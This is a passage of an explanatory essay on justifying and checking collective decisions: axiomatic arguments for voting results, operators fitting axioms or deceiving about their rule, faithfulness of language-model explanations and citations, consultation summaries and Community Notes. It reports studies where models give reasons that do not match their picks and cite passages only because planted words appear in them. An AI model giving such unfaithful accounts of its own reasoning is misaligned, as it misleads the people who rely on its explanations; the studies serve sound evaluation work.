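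Since only the margins matter, the algorithm can replace the real election with an artificial one that has the same margins and an obvious winner. It builds this election from two kinds of block. In an elementary block, two voters rank the same group of options at the top but in opposite orders, and also reverse the order of the rest, as in *abcd* and *badc*, where *a* and *b* should tie for the win. A cyclic block contains every rotation of one ranking, such as *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and all the options should tie. The algorithm needs at most on the order of m² different blocks to reproduce the margins of any election, if it may first copy all the real ballots the same number of times. It then uses reinforcement to combine the winners of the blocks, and cancellation to transfer the result to the real election. Each block adds a limited number of steps, however many voters there are.

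Peters and colleagues give a complete justification for an election with eight voters, who submit the rankings *adbc*, *bacd*, *badc*, *bdca*, *cabd*, *cadb*, *cdab* and *dacb*. The Borda rule elects *a* with 14 points, ahead of *c* with 12 and *b* and *d* with 11 each. The voters might well want a reason, because only one of them ranks *a* first, while three rank *b* first and three rank *c* first. The argument goes as follows.

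1. Two artificial elections, each with 16 voters in a cyclic pattern, should end in a complete tie. So should the two combined.
2. In another election, all 16 voters rank *a* first, so *a* should win. In a fourth, half of the eight voters submit *acbd* and half *cadb*, so *a* and *c* should tie. Combining these two makes *a* the winner.
3. Combining everything so far gives an election with 56 voters that *a* should win. Now copy each of the eight real ballots 16 times, which should not change the result. For every pair of options, the margin among these 128 ballots is the same as among the 56 artificial ones. The two elections should therefore have the same winner, *a*.

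Each step is easy to follow, but accepting the last one is a large concession, because a voter has to agree that only pairwise margins count and that *b* therefore gets no extra credit for its three first places. Anyone who objects to *a* because it has just one first place will object to this step. Boixel and Endriss did not allow arguments about hypothetical extra voters in their experiment, a restriction they considered reasonable for explanations meant for people. As a result, their program could not justify the Borda result in 18 cases where Borda declares a tie and the Condorcet principle picks one winner.

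A summary of the margins is shorter and may be more helpful. In the eight-voter election, *a* beats *b* and *d* by 5 to 3 and draws with *c*, while *c* draws with all the others. This summary doesn't prove from axioms that *a* should win, but a voter can check it against the ballots in a minute.

The second demonstration uses ballots from the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Peters and colleagues excluded a fifth candidate, who had 35 first-place votes, which left 3,352 ballots that rank four candidates. The explanation is barely longer than the one for eight voters, as expected if its length depends on the number of options.

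No other argument from the same axioms could be much shorter. Peters and colleagues prove this for ballots drawn at random. As the number of voters grows, the probability approaches 1 that every explanation of the Borda result needs at least on the order of m² steps. The proof treats the margins as coordinates in a space with m(m−1)/2 dimensions. Each verdict about a building block settles the winners along only one line in that space. If an argument uses fewer verdicts than there are dimensions, those lines cannot span the space. For almost every election, one can then construct a different voting rule that agrees with all the verdicts but returns a different result, so the argument has not established its conclusion.

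The lower bound thus covers almost every profile, with exceptions such as an election that matches a single building block and so needs only one step. The bound also depends on the type of axioms. For approval voting and plurality, which elects the option with the most first places, the corresponding bound grows only in proportion to m. Peters and colleagues think something similar might be possible for Borda with axioms that work directly on the m total scores, but they know of no suitable set.

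Whether an explanation of length m² is acceptable depends on the decision. With four restaurants, there are six pairs, and a group could read the argument. Peters and colleagues also discuss a system that allocates food donations by applying the Borda rule to predicted preferences, with hundreds of charities as the options. They call an explanation of quadratic length a "nonstarter" in that setting. With 300 charities, there would be 44,850 pairs.

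### Choosing the axioms to fit the result

An operator who already has a result can look for axioms that support it. An operator could justify any restaurant in the ratings table this way. The arguments for Z and Y have already been given, and X is the Condorcet winner, since three members prefer it to Y and four prefer it to Z. An operator with a private reason to send the group to Y could easily write a respectable explanation.

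Cailloux and Endriss give a clearer example, in which three people submit *abc* and two submit *bca*. The Condorcet principle justifies electing *a*, because three of the five prefer *a* to each rival. The Borda axioms justify electing *b*, which has 7 points against 6 for *a* and 2 for *c*. Each justification meets all four conditions for an audience that accepts its axioms. The theorem that one basis cannot justify two results doesn't prevent this conflict, because the two justifications use different bases.

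Boixel and Endriss regard this freedom as a strength, and for some purposes it is one. In one of their scenarios, colleagues discussing a business strategy take straw polls and check after each one which proposals have a principled argument behind them. The group needs to hear good arguments for several proposals at that point. But this freedom is a weakness when an operator is defending a decision it has already made.

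The formal conditions do little to stop an operator from writing an axiom to fit a chosen outcome. Cailloux and Endriss allow axioms that apply to a single profile, and they use one to argue against the Condorcet principle. Their example has 101 voters and nine options. The Condorcet winner beats every rival by 51 to 50, but no one ranks it first and 19 people rank it last. Another option is ranked first by 50 people and below fifth by no one. It is reasonable to adopt an axiom that this option should win for that particular profile. But an operator could also write the axiom "with these ballots, *b* should win". The resulting justification would have one step and satisfy relevance, explanatoriness and nontriviality. Only adequacy excludes it, and software can't determine adequacy, because it depends on what the audience accepts.

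The natural reply is that the operator should fix the axioms before anyone votes. Peters and colleagues describe their explanations as showing that the result satisfies principles the operator promised in advance to follow. This works well for the Borda axioms because they allow only one result for any set of ballots.

Axioms published in advance must also be consistent with one another. In the experiment with three voters, each of the 216 cases had exactly one justifiable result because a single voting rule satisfies all seven axioms in elections of that size. No rule satisfies all seven for larger elections and the full form of reinforcement. An operator who had announced the same axioms before the five-person election could still have justified either *a* or *b*.

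Boixel and Endriss suggest that a group could also rank the axioms in advance and let the highest-ranked set that settles an election decide it. If the Condorcet principle comes first and the Borda axioms second, the group elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the Borda winner. This is Black's rule. In the five-person election it picks *a*, and the operator no longer has a choice.

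### When the procedure breaks its own principles

A ranking of axioms can produce a procedure that violates some of them. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) calls this the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. Following a principle when making decisions doesn't guarantee that the decisions will satisfy it when someone evaluates them later.

The five-person election shows how this can happen under Black's rule. The five voters elect *a*, the Condorcet winner. Three more voters then submit *abc*, *bca* and *cab*. These ballots are symmetrical and would produce a three-way tie on their own, so by reinforcement they should not affect the result. But with all eight ballots, *a* only ties with *c*, so there is no Condorcet winner. The group turns to the Borda axioms and elects *b*, by 10 points to 9. The operator's justification for *b* would rely on reinforcement, which the group's procedure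 has violated.

Abramowitz and Mattei explain the paradox by distinguishing two things people may want from a decision. Some care about the result given the ballots ("the Borda winner should win"), while others care about the rule ("the group should use the Borda rule"). The second principle is also a claim about what would have happened if people had voted differently. The paradox can arise when someone combines the two kinds of principle, or when a principle prescribes different rules for different ballots, as this ranking does. It does not arise for principles purely of one kind or the other.

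Suppose a supporter of the Borda rule asks how the eight voters elected *b*, and the operator replies that the group used the Borda rule. The reply does no harm if the supporter only wanted the Borda winner to win. But it misleads them if they wanted the group to use the Borda rule, because with the first five ballots the Borda rule would have elected *b* and the group elected *a*. Abramowitz and Mattei call this counterfactual deception. It is hard to detect because people can usually see the ballots and the result, but not what the operator would have done with other ballots.

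Personalised explanations make it easier to deceive people in this way. In the three-voter example, *a* is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. The operator could tell one voter that the group always elects the Condorcet winner and another that it always uses the Borda rule. Both would be satisfied, but at least one statement must be false, because the Borda rule sometimes passes over a Condorcet winner. Abramowitz and Mattei note that people may discover the deception if they compare their explanations, audit the rule, or receive explanations for a series of decisions. The five-person election would expose it, because no outcome there would fit both statements.

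The same problem arises if an operator chooses, for each set of ballots, whichever rule the most participants would accept. Abramowitz and Mattei show that the rule the operator names is then not the one it would have used with other ballots. If the operator discloses this combined procedure, it may satisfy fewer people than a fixed rule would. In their example with three participants, only one of them would ever accept a decision under the combined procedure, whereas a simpler fixed rule would always satisfy one participant and sometimes two. An operator who ranks axioms should therefore publish the whole ranking and give everyone the same account of it, so that voters can judge the procedure actually in use.

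### Committees and budgets

Most of this work concerns elections with one winner. When voters choose a committee, or a city's residents choose projects to fund, people also want to know how the winners as a group represent the voters. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) proposes a method, Continuous Phragmén, for explaining how a given committee represents voters who can each approve any number of candidates. These explanations can certify that a committee is proportional, meaning that groups of voters with similar views get a fair share of the seats, but they are more detailed than a simple certificate.

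The axioms here set standards for the explanation, not for the voting rule. The paper treats most of them as sanity checks and warns against reading them as proof that an explanation is good. The method can explain any committee, however it was chosen, so the existence of an explanation does not justify the committee. A voter has to check what the explanation shows, such as whether a large group has little representation. The paper suggests that cities could also use such explanations to justify participatory budgeting results in a principled way.

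## Whether the explanation matches how the output was made

A method that can explain any committee can't show how the operator arrived at a particular one. For that, the explanation has to be faithful, meaning it correctly describes how the system produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. The paper is about language-processing software, but the difference is easier to see with a voting rule, because we know exactly what the rule does.

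Suppose the approval rule has picked Z from the ratings table. "Z has the most ratings above 3" is a faithful explanation. "Z is a safe choice that will suit everyone" may sound plausible to the four members who gave Z a 4, but the rule doesn't measure how safe a choice is, and member 5 gave Z a 1. "Four of you gave Z a 4" is accurate about the ratings but doesn't describe how the system chose. "Z has the most approvals" describes the rule correctly but is incomplete, because it leaves out the threshold, which determines whether Z or Y wins.

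Readers can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can only judge whether an explanation is plausible, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. An unfaithful explanation can also help people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better at their task because they trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights don't show how the model works.

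A test of faithfulness has to compare the explanation with the system's behaviour. Testers can delete the inputs that supposedly mattered most, as in the test of reversing sets, or keep only those inputs, and check whether the output changes. They can also give people the inputs and the explanation and ask them to predict the output. A single output is weak evidence, because different rules often produce the same output. If restaurant Y closes, the additive rule and least misery both pick X, so someone who sees only that result can't tell which rule the operator used.

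Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be strictly faithful, because explanations are approximations that lose information. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or type of input. That standard is reasonable for a neural network, but an operator who only adds up ratings can describe the rule exactly and has no reason to give an approximation.

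### A template that gets the facts wrong

In their user study, Waterschoot and Tintarev used a one-sentence explanation for each rule. The additive and approval explanations only restate the rule. The explanation for least misery is that no group member "has a real problem with it".

The groups in the study had already used the system three times and were getting a fourth recommendation. Suppose our group has already been to Y, so only X and Z are left. The lowest rating is 2 for X and 1 for Z, so least misery picks X. Member 5 gave X a 2 out of 5 but then reads that nobody has a real problem with it.

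The template reflects the right rule, since least misery does depend on the least satisfied member, but it misstates the facts. The same sentence was defensible for Y, which nobody rated below 3. The additive and approval templates can't fail in this way because they only compare the options, and the winner always has the highest total or the most approvals. Least misery also only compares options, choosing the one whose lowest rating is highest, and that rating may still be low. As a group works through its list of restaurants, the lowest rating of each new pick can only fall or stay level, so the template is more likely to be false for later picks. The phrase "avoids misery within the group", which Felfernig and colleagues suggest, has the same problem.

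A reader who takes the template literally could also wrongly conclude that the system rejects any restaurant a member dislikes. Under that rule, it should have rejected both X and Z.

A better explanation would be: "The system picks the restaurant whose lowest rating is highest. The lowest rating is 2 out of 5 for X and 1 for Z, so it recommends X, though at least one of you may not enjoy it." This states the rule and the ratings correctly, and software can fill in the numbers. An operator who prefers the friendlier template could keep it for restaurants that nobody rates below 3 and use the longer one for the rest.

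### When a language model makes the choice

When the system uses a fixed rule, the operator knows what a faithful explanation has to contain. This is much less clear when a language model makes the recommendation without being given a rule. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) asked four small models to recommend ten items to a group of four people and explain how they chose them. The researchers invented 1,500 groups, with random ratings from 0 to 100 for 25, 50 or 75 items. They then scored how closely each list matched the top ten under several rules, with 1 for a perfect match.

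With 25 items, the models' lists scored between 0.89 and 0.92 against the additive rule, compared with 0.67 for a random list. With 75 items, they scored between 0.72 and 0.81, compared with 0.41 for a random list. The most common explanation was that the model had averaged the ratings. This explanation fits the scores fairly well, because averaging and adding give the same list when everyone has rated every item.

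Other explanations fit less well. With 25 items, the lists from Google's Gemma 3 were closest to a rule that picks the items with the highest single rating (0.95, against 0.91 for the additive rule), but 74% of its explanations mentioned averaging. The two scores are close, so this only hints at a mismatch. Llama 3.1 often gave no usable reason. With 25 items, 76% of its explanations cited popularity without defining it, for instance by calling the items "well-liked by the group". Mistral NeMo mentioned diversity in 11% of its explanations with 25 items and in 64% with 75. The items were anonymous, so the model could judge a list's diversity only from the ratings.

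Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models may actually have balanced average ratings against similarity and diversity, which would help explain why matches were worse with longer tables. The models could equally have made more mistakes when given more numbers and then produced stock reasons. The study compares averages across many groups, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

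Newer models are much better at applying a rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on cases where two people rate five options, and the additive rule and least misery select different ones. When the prompt named one of the two rules, the models picked the option that rule selects in all 1,500 trials.

Without a named rule, the models' choices followed no stable pattern. GPT's picks matched the additive rule in 95.5% of cases with randomly generated ratings, but only 55.6% with real film ratings. Claude's matched it in 43.9% and 26.9%, respectively. Repeating the same prompt changed the pick in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. In those cases, an explanation that presents the pick as a consequence of the ratings omits that another run produced a different one.

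In one of Du's examples, the first person rates option C 1 and option D 4, while the second rates them 9 and 4. C has the higher total (10 to 8), and D has the higher minimum (4 to 1). Du let the models choose a reasonable method and asked them to explain it briefly. GPT and Qwen picked C and mentioned the combined ratings, while Claude picked D and mentioned the lowest rating. Each reason fits the pick, but as Du points out, a pick that agrees with a rule doesn't show that the model followed it. A better test would collect the reasons a model gives over many such choices and check whether they predict its picks.

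Asking for a reason may also affect the decision. With randomly generated ratings, 59% of Qwen's picks were additive when the prompt asked only for a recommendation, compared with 81% when it also let the model choose the method and asked for an explanation. The second prompt made both changes at once, so Du can't tell which one mattered.

The simplest remedy is to let the group choose the rule. When the prompt left this choice to the users, the models' responses almost always listed which option would win under each approach and included a question about which approach to use. Ordinary software can then apply the chosen rule, and the explanation can describe it exactly.

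### Four tests for a cited summary

This remedy doesn't work for a summary of consultation responses, because no formula turns thousands of texts into a few pages of prose. Operators usually offer citations instead. If a summary contains the sentence "Many respondents worried about cost", with a quotation from response 412, there are four things to test.

| Test | What it asks | How to check |
|---|---|---|
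| Existence | Does response 412 contain the quotation? | Compare the texts |
| Support | Does the evidence back up the sentence? | Read response 412 and count similar responses |
| Reliance | Did the model use the responses to write the sentence? | Change or delete responses and run the model again |
| Coverage | Does the summary leave out anything important? | Compare the summary with all the responses |

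Existence is the easiest to test, and the 99.1% match rate for the submissions on the Digital Fairness Act shows that a model can do well on it. Support is harder. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that extracts citations from court judgments and links each one to the legal issue it helped to resolve. Most of the citations that human annotators marked as irrelevant appeared in the judgment but had no bearing on the linked issue. The model also stated why the judge had used each citation, and the annotators found about 80% of these reasons correct.

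When a consultation summary says that many people worried about cost, it needs a count to support the claim, because a single response shows only that one person did. The summary should link each claim about numbers to the full set of responses behind it, with one or two quotations as illustrations.

Researchers often use "faithfulness" to mean support, so their results are easy to misread. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) measures faithfulness by how closely a cited passage matches the meaning of a claim. It also reports substantial gains from aligning a model's citations with the closest matching passages afterwards. This step can improve support, but it can't show that the model relied on those passages, because the model has already written the claim.

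### Citations that follow the wording

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the model received the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?", answers "Berlin" from memory, and then finds a document that agrees. Its citation is correct but not faithful, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same answer and citation as if the model had used the document.

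One experiment tested whether a model would cite a passage just because it contained a phrase from the answer. Command R+, a model trained to cite sources, answered questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone adds no information, so the model should not cite the passage for it. Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

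Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

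They also ran the model on the same passages without the planted words, as a control. For relevant but previously uncited passages, the planted words led the model to cite them in 9 to 15% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, and in 3% on a set about web text. Without the planted words, the rate was zero. The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another claim. The model cited these somewhere in its answer in 79 to 90% of cases with the planted words and in 100% of cases without them. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the planted claim, the effect of the planted words was 11 to 20 percentage points.

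Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so it is unclear how much of their 55% came from the planted words. The gap between their 57% and the 3 to 15% for the smaller model may come from differences in the models, the planted phrases or how each team counted. Both studies found the problem, but an operator could not apply either study's rate to a different system.

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had trained this way from the same Qwen model. None was detectably better than the original, and one was worse by 3 points on the web questions. The test would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words, but they have not tried this.

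The planted-text test also has limits. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite any passage that contains the words, and they did not check the cases by hand. The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have found Ledger's name in the article or remembered it from training, and in either case moved the citation to the matching words. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model can produce identical text from a document or from memory, and concludes that assessing faithfulness requires looking inside the model. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of legal reasoning by language models, also warns against treating citations as sufficient evidence of faithful reasoning.

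None of these experiments used consultation responses, but a similar failure could occur with them. A model trained on many public debates could use that training to write that people worry about cost, and pick out response 412 afterwards. To test for this, the operator would have to delete every response that mentions cost, not just response 412, and run the model several times with and without them to allow for random variation. If the sentence about cost keeps appearing when no response mentions cost, the model did not get it from the respondents.

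A reader who only wants to know whether people worry about cost, such as a minister, can ignore reliance. If response 412 is genuine and a count confirms that many people worried about cost, the sentence is true however the model came to write it. Reliance matters to a respondent who wants to know whether the system took account of their answer. It also affects the rest of the summary, because a model that generates typical opinions instead of drawing on the responses is likely to miss unexpected ones.

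### Who drops out of the summary

Checking every sentence of a summary can't show what it leaves out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset for measuring how well summaries represent the people whose opinions they summarize. The researchers asked people in the United States ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and health insurance, and collected 300 written opinions on each question. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of sets of these opinions.

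Another 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each wrote an opinion on one question and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary of opinions on the same question.

Human judgements on this scale are expensive, so the researchers looked for software to replace them. They gave language models the same instructions as the human judges and measured the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation never exceeded 0.4. Adding a few examples of human judgements to the instructions made little difference, and the best result was then 0.42, for GPT-5 on how well a summary represents a view. The researchers also trained a small language model on 3,600 of the human judgements.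 This model's correlation with human scores averaged about 0.48, but was only between 0.05 and 0.23 on two new questions. An operator should therefore check it against human judgements before relying on it for a new consultation.

It is hard to know how high these correlations could go, because people rated the summaries from their own point of view and only one person provided each judgement. The study therefore doesn't show how closely two people with the same opinion would agree about the same summary.

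The researchers used the trained judge, not people, to compare 18 language models. Each model summarised sets of 10 to 300 opinions, and the judge scored every summary against every opinion in the set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overall scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini. Scores improved as the sets grew to about 100 opinions and then levelled off.

To test whether the summaries neglected people with minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented those who said yes less well than they represented everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

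The researchers then used software to pick out responses with unusual content. The average gap for these responses was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across all ten original questions it was about 0.036, and it appeared in every model. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so the smaller size of the minority groups doesn't explain the difference.

These gaps are easier to interpret on the scale from 1 to 5 that people used. The researchers had extended that scale to make room for the comparisons, and the judge's scale from 0 to 1 covers eight points of it. A gap of 0.02 to 0.08 is therefore about 0.2 to 0.6 of a point. The average difference is modest, but the summary could still have omitted a few people's views entirely.

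"Minority" also has an unusual meaning in these results. It covers people who thought their own view was unusual and people whose responses were picked out as unusual by software. Fewer than 10% of the people in these two groups belonged to both. Many in the first group had written something ordinary, such as that they were not sure what the tariffs would do, while the second included someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. For the tariff question, the software searched for unusual responses separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided. An opponent with conventional reasons would therefore not count as a minority unless they saw themselves as one, even if opponents were heavily outnumbered. The study gives good reason to worry about how summaries treat unusual views, but it doesn't directly test whether a summary understates the smaller side of a dispute.

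Some of the gap could also come from the judge, which may give low scores to unusual responses because their wording is unfamiliar, even when the summary covers them. The comparison with random groups doesn't rule this out. To settle it, people would have to rate the summaries from the minority groups' point of view. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

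### Deciding what a summary must include

A summary of 1,000 responses has to omit most of what people wrote, and omitting trivial details is not a failure. A test of coverage therefore needs a standard for which points are important. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests adding fairness constraints but doesn't test any.

One possible standard is justified representation, a principle from research on voting that Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) use in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* to choose which comments a platform should highlight. Suppose a platform has *n* users and highlights *k* comments. If a group of at least *n/k* users all approve of the same comment, the platform must highlight at least one comment that at least one member of the group approves of.

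In one example, a platform has six users and highlights three comments, so a group of two is large enough to be entitled to representation under a principle called justified representation. The platform ranks comments by how much approval they get from both of two opposing camps. The top three all appeal to the same two users, who might be called moderates, and the other four users approve of none of them. Those four form two pairs, each with a comment that both members like, so justified representation requires the platform to represent both pairs. In an experiment with comments about campus protests, applying the principle gave more people a comment they approved of without making the selection worse on other measures of quality.

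For a consultation with 1,000 respondents and a summary with ten quotations, the principle would protect any group of 100 people who share a view. An operator could choose the quotations this way first and then have a language model write a summary around them. Anyone could check whether all ten views appear in the text. Revel and colleagues only selected comments, so this use would need its own test. The operator would also need to know who agrees with whom. Respondents don't usually rate each other's answers, so the operator would have to ask them to, or use a model to predict their ratings.

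The guarantee is also weak, because a group counts as represented as soon as one member approves of one of the quotations. It does not cover groups of fewer than 100, which is a serious gap in a consultation, where a single response may deserve a place in the summary because it points out that the proposal is unlawful.

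## Whether an outsider can check the output

The operator of a consultation can delete every response that mentions cost and rerun the model to see whether the summary changes. An outsider usually has neither the responses nor the model, and so has to trust the operator's report of the result. How much an outsider's check proves depends on whether it covers one item, the whole computation or the inputs.

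An outsider can check one item by comparing it with its source. Member 5 can confirm that the ratings table has a 2 for restaurant X, and a reader of a consultation report can trace a quotation to the submission it came from. This requires only the item, the source and a link between them, but it doesn't check the rest of the output, which could still be wrong.

An outsider can check the whole computation by repeating it, which requires the complete profile, the exact rule with all its settings, and the published output. Anyone with the ratings table and the threshold can confirm in a minute that restaurant Z wins under the approval rule.

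To check the inputs, an outsider must find out whether they came from real, eligible people, whether the operator included everyone, and whether the entries match what those people think. An outsider can't establish this from the operator's files alone. If the operator had changed member 4's rating of Z from 4 to 3, Z and X would tie with three approvals each, and anyone who recomputed the altered table would confirm the tie. Only member 4 could spot the change. Even if all five members check their own rows and someone adds up the columns, the operator could still have added a sixth row for a person who doesn't exist. To rule that out, the outsider needs a list of the group's members from someone other than the operator.

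Repeating the computation is harder when a language model does part of it. In Du's experiments, the same prompt produced a different pick in 8 to 20% of cases, so a mismatch between two runs is not evidence of tampering. If the operator publishes the model's output at each step, outsiders can recompute what ordinary software did afterwards, such as merging and counting labels. They can also check a random sample of the model's labels by reading the responses.

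### How Community Notes decides

Community Notes is one of the few large aggregation systems whose whole computation outsiders can repeat. X publishes the code and also releases the notes and ratings, which reduces contributors' privacy somewhat. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that Facebook and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm but give no access to their data or code. Users of those platforms may know roughly how the algorithm works but still be unable to check any individual decision.

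Contributors rate a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then fits a model that predicts the rating each contributor would give each note:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

- μ is a global average term, which reflects how readily contributors in general rate notes as helpful. Truong and colleagues give its value on the full data as 0.17.
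- The rater intercept, i(rater), measures how generous this contributor is. A "helpful" from someone who likes almost every note does little for the note's score.
- The note intercept, i(note), is the helpfulness that remains after the model has accounted for generosity and viewpoint. It largely determines whether X shows the note.
- The rater factor and the note factor stand for viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two have the same sign, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when the signs differ.

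The software chooses the values that minimize the squared error between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty as 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Because the penalty is five times as large for intercepts, the model attributes ratings to viewpoints where it can. A note gets a high intercept only if viewpoints can't account for its good ratings.

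According to Truong and colleagues, the basic rule in the June 2025 code is to show a note if its intercept is above 0.4 and its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same 0.4 threshold and adds that a note with an intercept below −0.05 counts as "not helpful". Notes in between need more ratings. The production system makes further adjustments, such as for confidence and topic, so these thresholds are not the complete rule.

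Suppose two notes each get 60 ratings, and each rating is either "helpful" or "not helpful". The raters belong to two camps, one with a factor of +1 and the other with a factor of −1, and every rater has an intercept of 0. We ignore the penalties to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the +1 camp | 21 of 30 (70%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| "Helpful" ratings from the −1 camp | 21 of 30 (70%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
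| All "helpful" ratings | 42 of 60 (70%) | **46 of 60 (77%)** |
| Note intercept | **0.53** | 0.33 |
| Note factor | 0 | 0.40 |
| Shown? | Yes | No |

For note Q, the model must predict an average of 0.90 in the +1 camp and 0.10 in the −1 camp. An intercept of 0.33 and a factor of 0.40 give these values, because 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.40 = 0.90 and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.40 = 0.10. The intercept is the mean of the two camp averages (0.50) minus 0.17, so each camp counts equally however many raters it has. X shows only P, although Q has more "helpful" ratings.

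In the same example, if all 50 raters in the +1 camp had found Q helpful, its intercept would have risen only to 0.38. Two more "helpful" ratings from the −1 camp would have raised it to 0.43, and X would have shown the note.

### What the factor measures

X is often said to show a note when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The software gives each contributor a single number that helps explain who rates notes alike, and it doesn't ask about their politics. Whether a number is positive or negative means nothing by itself, since reversing all the signs leaves every predicted rating the same.

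Raters whose factors have opposite signs don't necessarily disagree much. If two equally generous raters have factors of 0.1 and −0.1, the model predicts that their ratings of note Q will differ by only 0.08. It predicts that any two equally generous raters will rate note P the same, because P's factor is 0.

A single number also captures only one kind of disagreement. According to Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, the designers chose one dimension to avoid reading too much into the ratings of a small initial group of contributors. Truong and colleagues point out that people's biases can also follow race, gender, age or income. Suppose that 70% of each camp is young, and that every young rater and no older rater finds note P helpful. The ratings would be exactly those in the table, and the model would treat the note as one that both camps like, although it completely divides the young from the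 old.

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs found some evidence for the usual description. They fitted a model with 200 numbers per rater, then measured how similar these numbers were for pairs of raters who had rated at least five of the same notes. The average similarity was 0.136 for pairs who agreed about a note and −0.097 for pairs who disagreed, and the similarities of all pairs formed two distinct peaks. Some of the gap between the averages is inevitable, because the model learned the numbers from the same ratings.

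In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) estimated each rater's political leaning from their ratings of notes on posts by Republican and Democratic accounts. They then measured the distance between the two political groups, where values above 2 indicate two separate groups. The distance was 2.80 for the least active tenth of raters and 4.17 for the most active tenth. This makes it plausible that the main divide is political, especially among people who rate a lot, but the study did not test the algorithm's own factor. It would be more accurate to say that contributors on both sides of the main divide in past ratings found a displayed note helpful.

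### Running the code again

The released data don't include the factors and intercepts, so an outsider has to run the code to obtain them. According to X's *Note ranking code*, the program produces scores and statuses that match those in production at the time of the data. To reproduce the results exactly, an outsider has to run the first of the computation's two stages on data an hour older than the data for the second.

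Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Request a Note*, applied X's published rule to data from 20 May 2025, which contained about 1.8 million notes and 150 million ratings. The note statuses they computed matched X's in 99.7% of cases. This is strong evidence that X followed the rule. If X had secretly exempted many accounts, for instance, the notes on their posts would have shown up as mismatches.

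If the rate covers all the notes, about 5,400 did not match. The timing of the two stages may explain some of these. The mismatch rate could also be higher among the notes that people see without raising the overall rate much, since Truong and colleagues cite a figure that only 8.3% of the notes submitted up to January 2025 became "helpful". If every mismatch involved a "helpful" note, about 4% of "helpful" notes would be affected. A list of the mismatches would help show whether they are concentrated on particular accounts or topics.

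### What a perfect match leaves open

Even a 100% match would show only that X applied the published rule to the published ratings. If X had removed some ratings before releasing the file, both runs would lack them and still agree. They would also agree if many of the ratings came from fake accounts.

The ratings may also reflect something other than the raters' opinion of the note. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account whose claim it disputed then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and the note lost its status after about a day. The investigation found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and a second channel. A rerun would reproduce the note's status before and after the appeal, but would not show whether the appeal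 caused the change.

Many notes lose their status without any known appeal, because X keeps updating each note's status as new ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* follows 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and finds that 13,202 (30.2%) later disappeared. The number of ratings rose sharply once a note was visible. Contributors with views similar to the note's author became more favourable, while those with opposing views became more negative. Notes about health or politics, and notes on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear.

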